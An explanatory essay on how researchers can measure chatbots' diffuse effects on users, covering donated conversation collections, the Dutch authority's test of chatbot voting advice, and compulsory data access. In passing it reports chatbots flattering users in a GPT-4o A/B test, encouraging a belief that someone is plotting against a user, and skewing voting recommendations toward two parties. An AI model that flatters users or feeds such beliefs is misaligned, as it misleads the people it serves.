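Suppose 1% of users have come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that someone is plotting against them, and that these users are a third as likely as others to share their conversations with a university. Only about 0.34% of the panel would then have this belief. With 74,000 people, the margin of error would be about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate would be only about a third of the true rate.

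Some evidence on donors is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared people who donated their ChatGPT histories with others in the same group of established users who didn't. The median donor had 0.252 conversations a day, almost the same as the median non-donor's 0.259. But both groups had already signed up for online research. People can also use a chatbot equally often for very different things, and someone with an embarrassing history has more reason to keep it private. The same paper found that 76.5% of 408 eligible donors used another chatbot more than once a month, so even a full ChatGPT history can miss some of a person's AI use.

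European law offers a second way to collect conversations, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then pass on to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered conversations this way from 300 people, paying each $5 for their history and $2 for a survey. It accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) recruited 1,252 paid participants from four countries in the Global South, who exported their histories with ChatGPT's own download feature. The AI Observatory, which Guo describes, instead pooled seven existing collections that cover 52 models.

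| Collection | People | Conversations | Conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | 5,000 | 24,521 | 5 |
| Rutgers University | 73,852 | 3.9 million | 53 |
| *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | 1,252 | 202,590 | 162 |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 300 | 138,000 | 460 |

The last column matters for effects that build up slowly. Five conversations per person are enough to compare models, but not to see whether someone relies increasingly on a chatbot over a year. The collections with the longest histories could show that, but they are the smallest, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* deliberately excluded light users.

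None of these collections includes a control group, and a donated history contains only what someone typed and what the chatbot answered. Researchers could add a control group by surveying the same people regularly and changing how a randomly chosen subset of them uses the chatbot.

### Asking chatbots how to vote in the Netherlands

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, which also coordinates algorithm supervision, tested chatbots as voting advisers. One in ten Dutch citizens said they planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice, according to Erikson.

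The authority gave popular chatbots sets of political opinions and checked whether they recommended the party that fitted those opinions. The chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, and rarely recommended centrist parties. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties.

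This was a good output test. It had a clear standard, since a voter's opinions can be compared with the parties' positions. The researchers needed no private data or permission from the companies. The fault was also large and consistent in direction, which made it much easier to find than a slight change of emphasis.

But the test didn't measure votes. Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot, and it recommends one of the two parties to 40% of them when another would suit them better. If one in ten of those misadvised voters follows the advice, 0.4% of all votes change, or about half a seat in the 150-seat parliament. If half do, 2% change, or three seats, which could easily decide who forms a government. The test provides some evidence about the 40%, but none about how many people follow the advice.

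The election result also doesn't show whether the chatbots influenced voters. Both parties lost seats compared with 2023, the PVV falling from 37 to 26 and GroenLinks–PvdA from 25 to 20, but they might have lost more without the chatbots.

A regulator may not need to know how large the effect is before acting, because advice that often names the wrong party is faulty whether or not anyone follows it. Brazil's electoral court went further in March 2026 and banned chatbot voting advice. Erikson would rather have the advice independently audited than banned, because a chatbot can explain parties' positions to people who would never read a manifesto. The Princeton result suggests that such audits should use real accounts and examine more than explicit recommendations.

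### The case for compulsory access

Data donations and output tests are useful substitutes, but a company already has the data that both lack. It could draw a random sample from all its users, including light users and those who would never join a research panel. It also knows which users got which version of a model, and when.

Voluntary access is unreliable. Belli gives several examples from social media. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. A company can withdraw such access when the results start to look bad, and researchers who depend on it may avoid topics that might lead the company to cut them off.

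Belli compares AI with food, where the law defines what "safe" means and public inspectors take their own samples. The comparison supports independent checks, but a food inspector can check the bacteria in a piece of chicken against a legal limit, and no law sets such a limit for flattery by chatbots.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The strongest objection to compulsory access is that it exposes people who never agreed to take part in research. Belli, who favours outside audits, stresses that chatbot users often state outright the weaknesses that social media companies have to infer. Users also describe their husbands, patients and colleagues. Removing names may not help much if the user has described an unusual illness and a small town.

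Studies of donated conversations can reduce privacy risks. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations from people who chose to contribute them and were paid for it. The researchers received no direct identifiers, kept the data on restricted systems and reported only aggregate results. Compulsory access could include all of these safeguards except consent, which is the most important protection for users but also the main source of bias in the research.

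Researchers may need to read far fewer conversations than the privacy objection assumes. To check the severe flags in Anthropic's study of Claude, for example, vetted researchers could read about 200 conversations in a secure room, with names removed, and the other 1.5 million would stay private. Objecting even to 200 is reasonable, but the size of the intrusion should affect the decision.

The company could also invite a random sample of users to share their histories with researchers. Many would refuse, but the company could still tell the researchers how often those who accept and those who refuse use the chatbot, and how often its classifiers flag each group's conversations. This would not reveal any conversation. If 0.3% of those who accept have flagged conversations, compared with 1% of those who refuse, the researchers would know that their sample understates the problem and roughly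 by how much.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to this kind of audit, because an auditor of diffuse effects mostly needs to know who got which version and what happened to them. A company has good reasons to protect its training methods, and publishing the details of a safety filter might help people evade it. But OpenAI could have reported how often each version of GPT-4o flattered users in the April 2025 A/B test without revealing how it trained either one. The larger risk is delay, since a company can dispute each request and competitors have no reason to disclose more than the law requires.

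Even full access would cover only what the company has recorded. Researchers would have to ask users what they did afterwards, and that would still require the users' consent.
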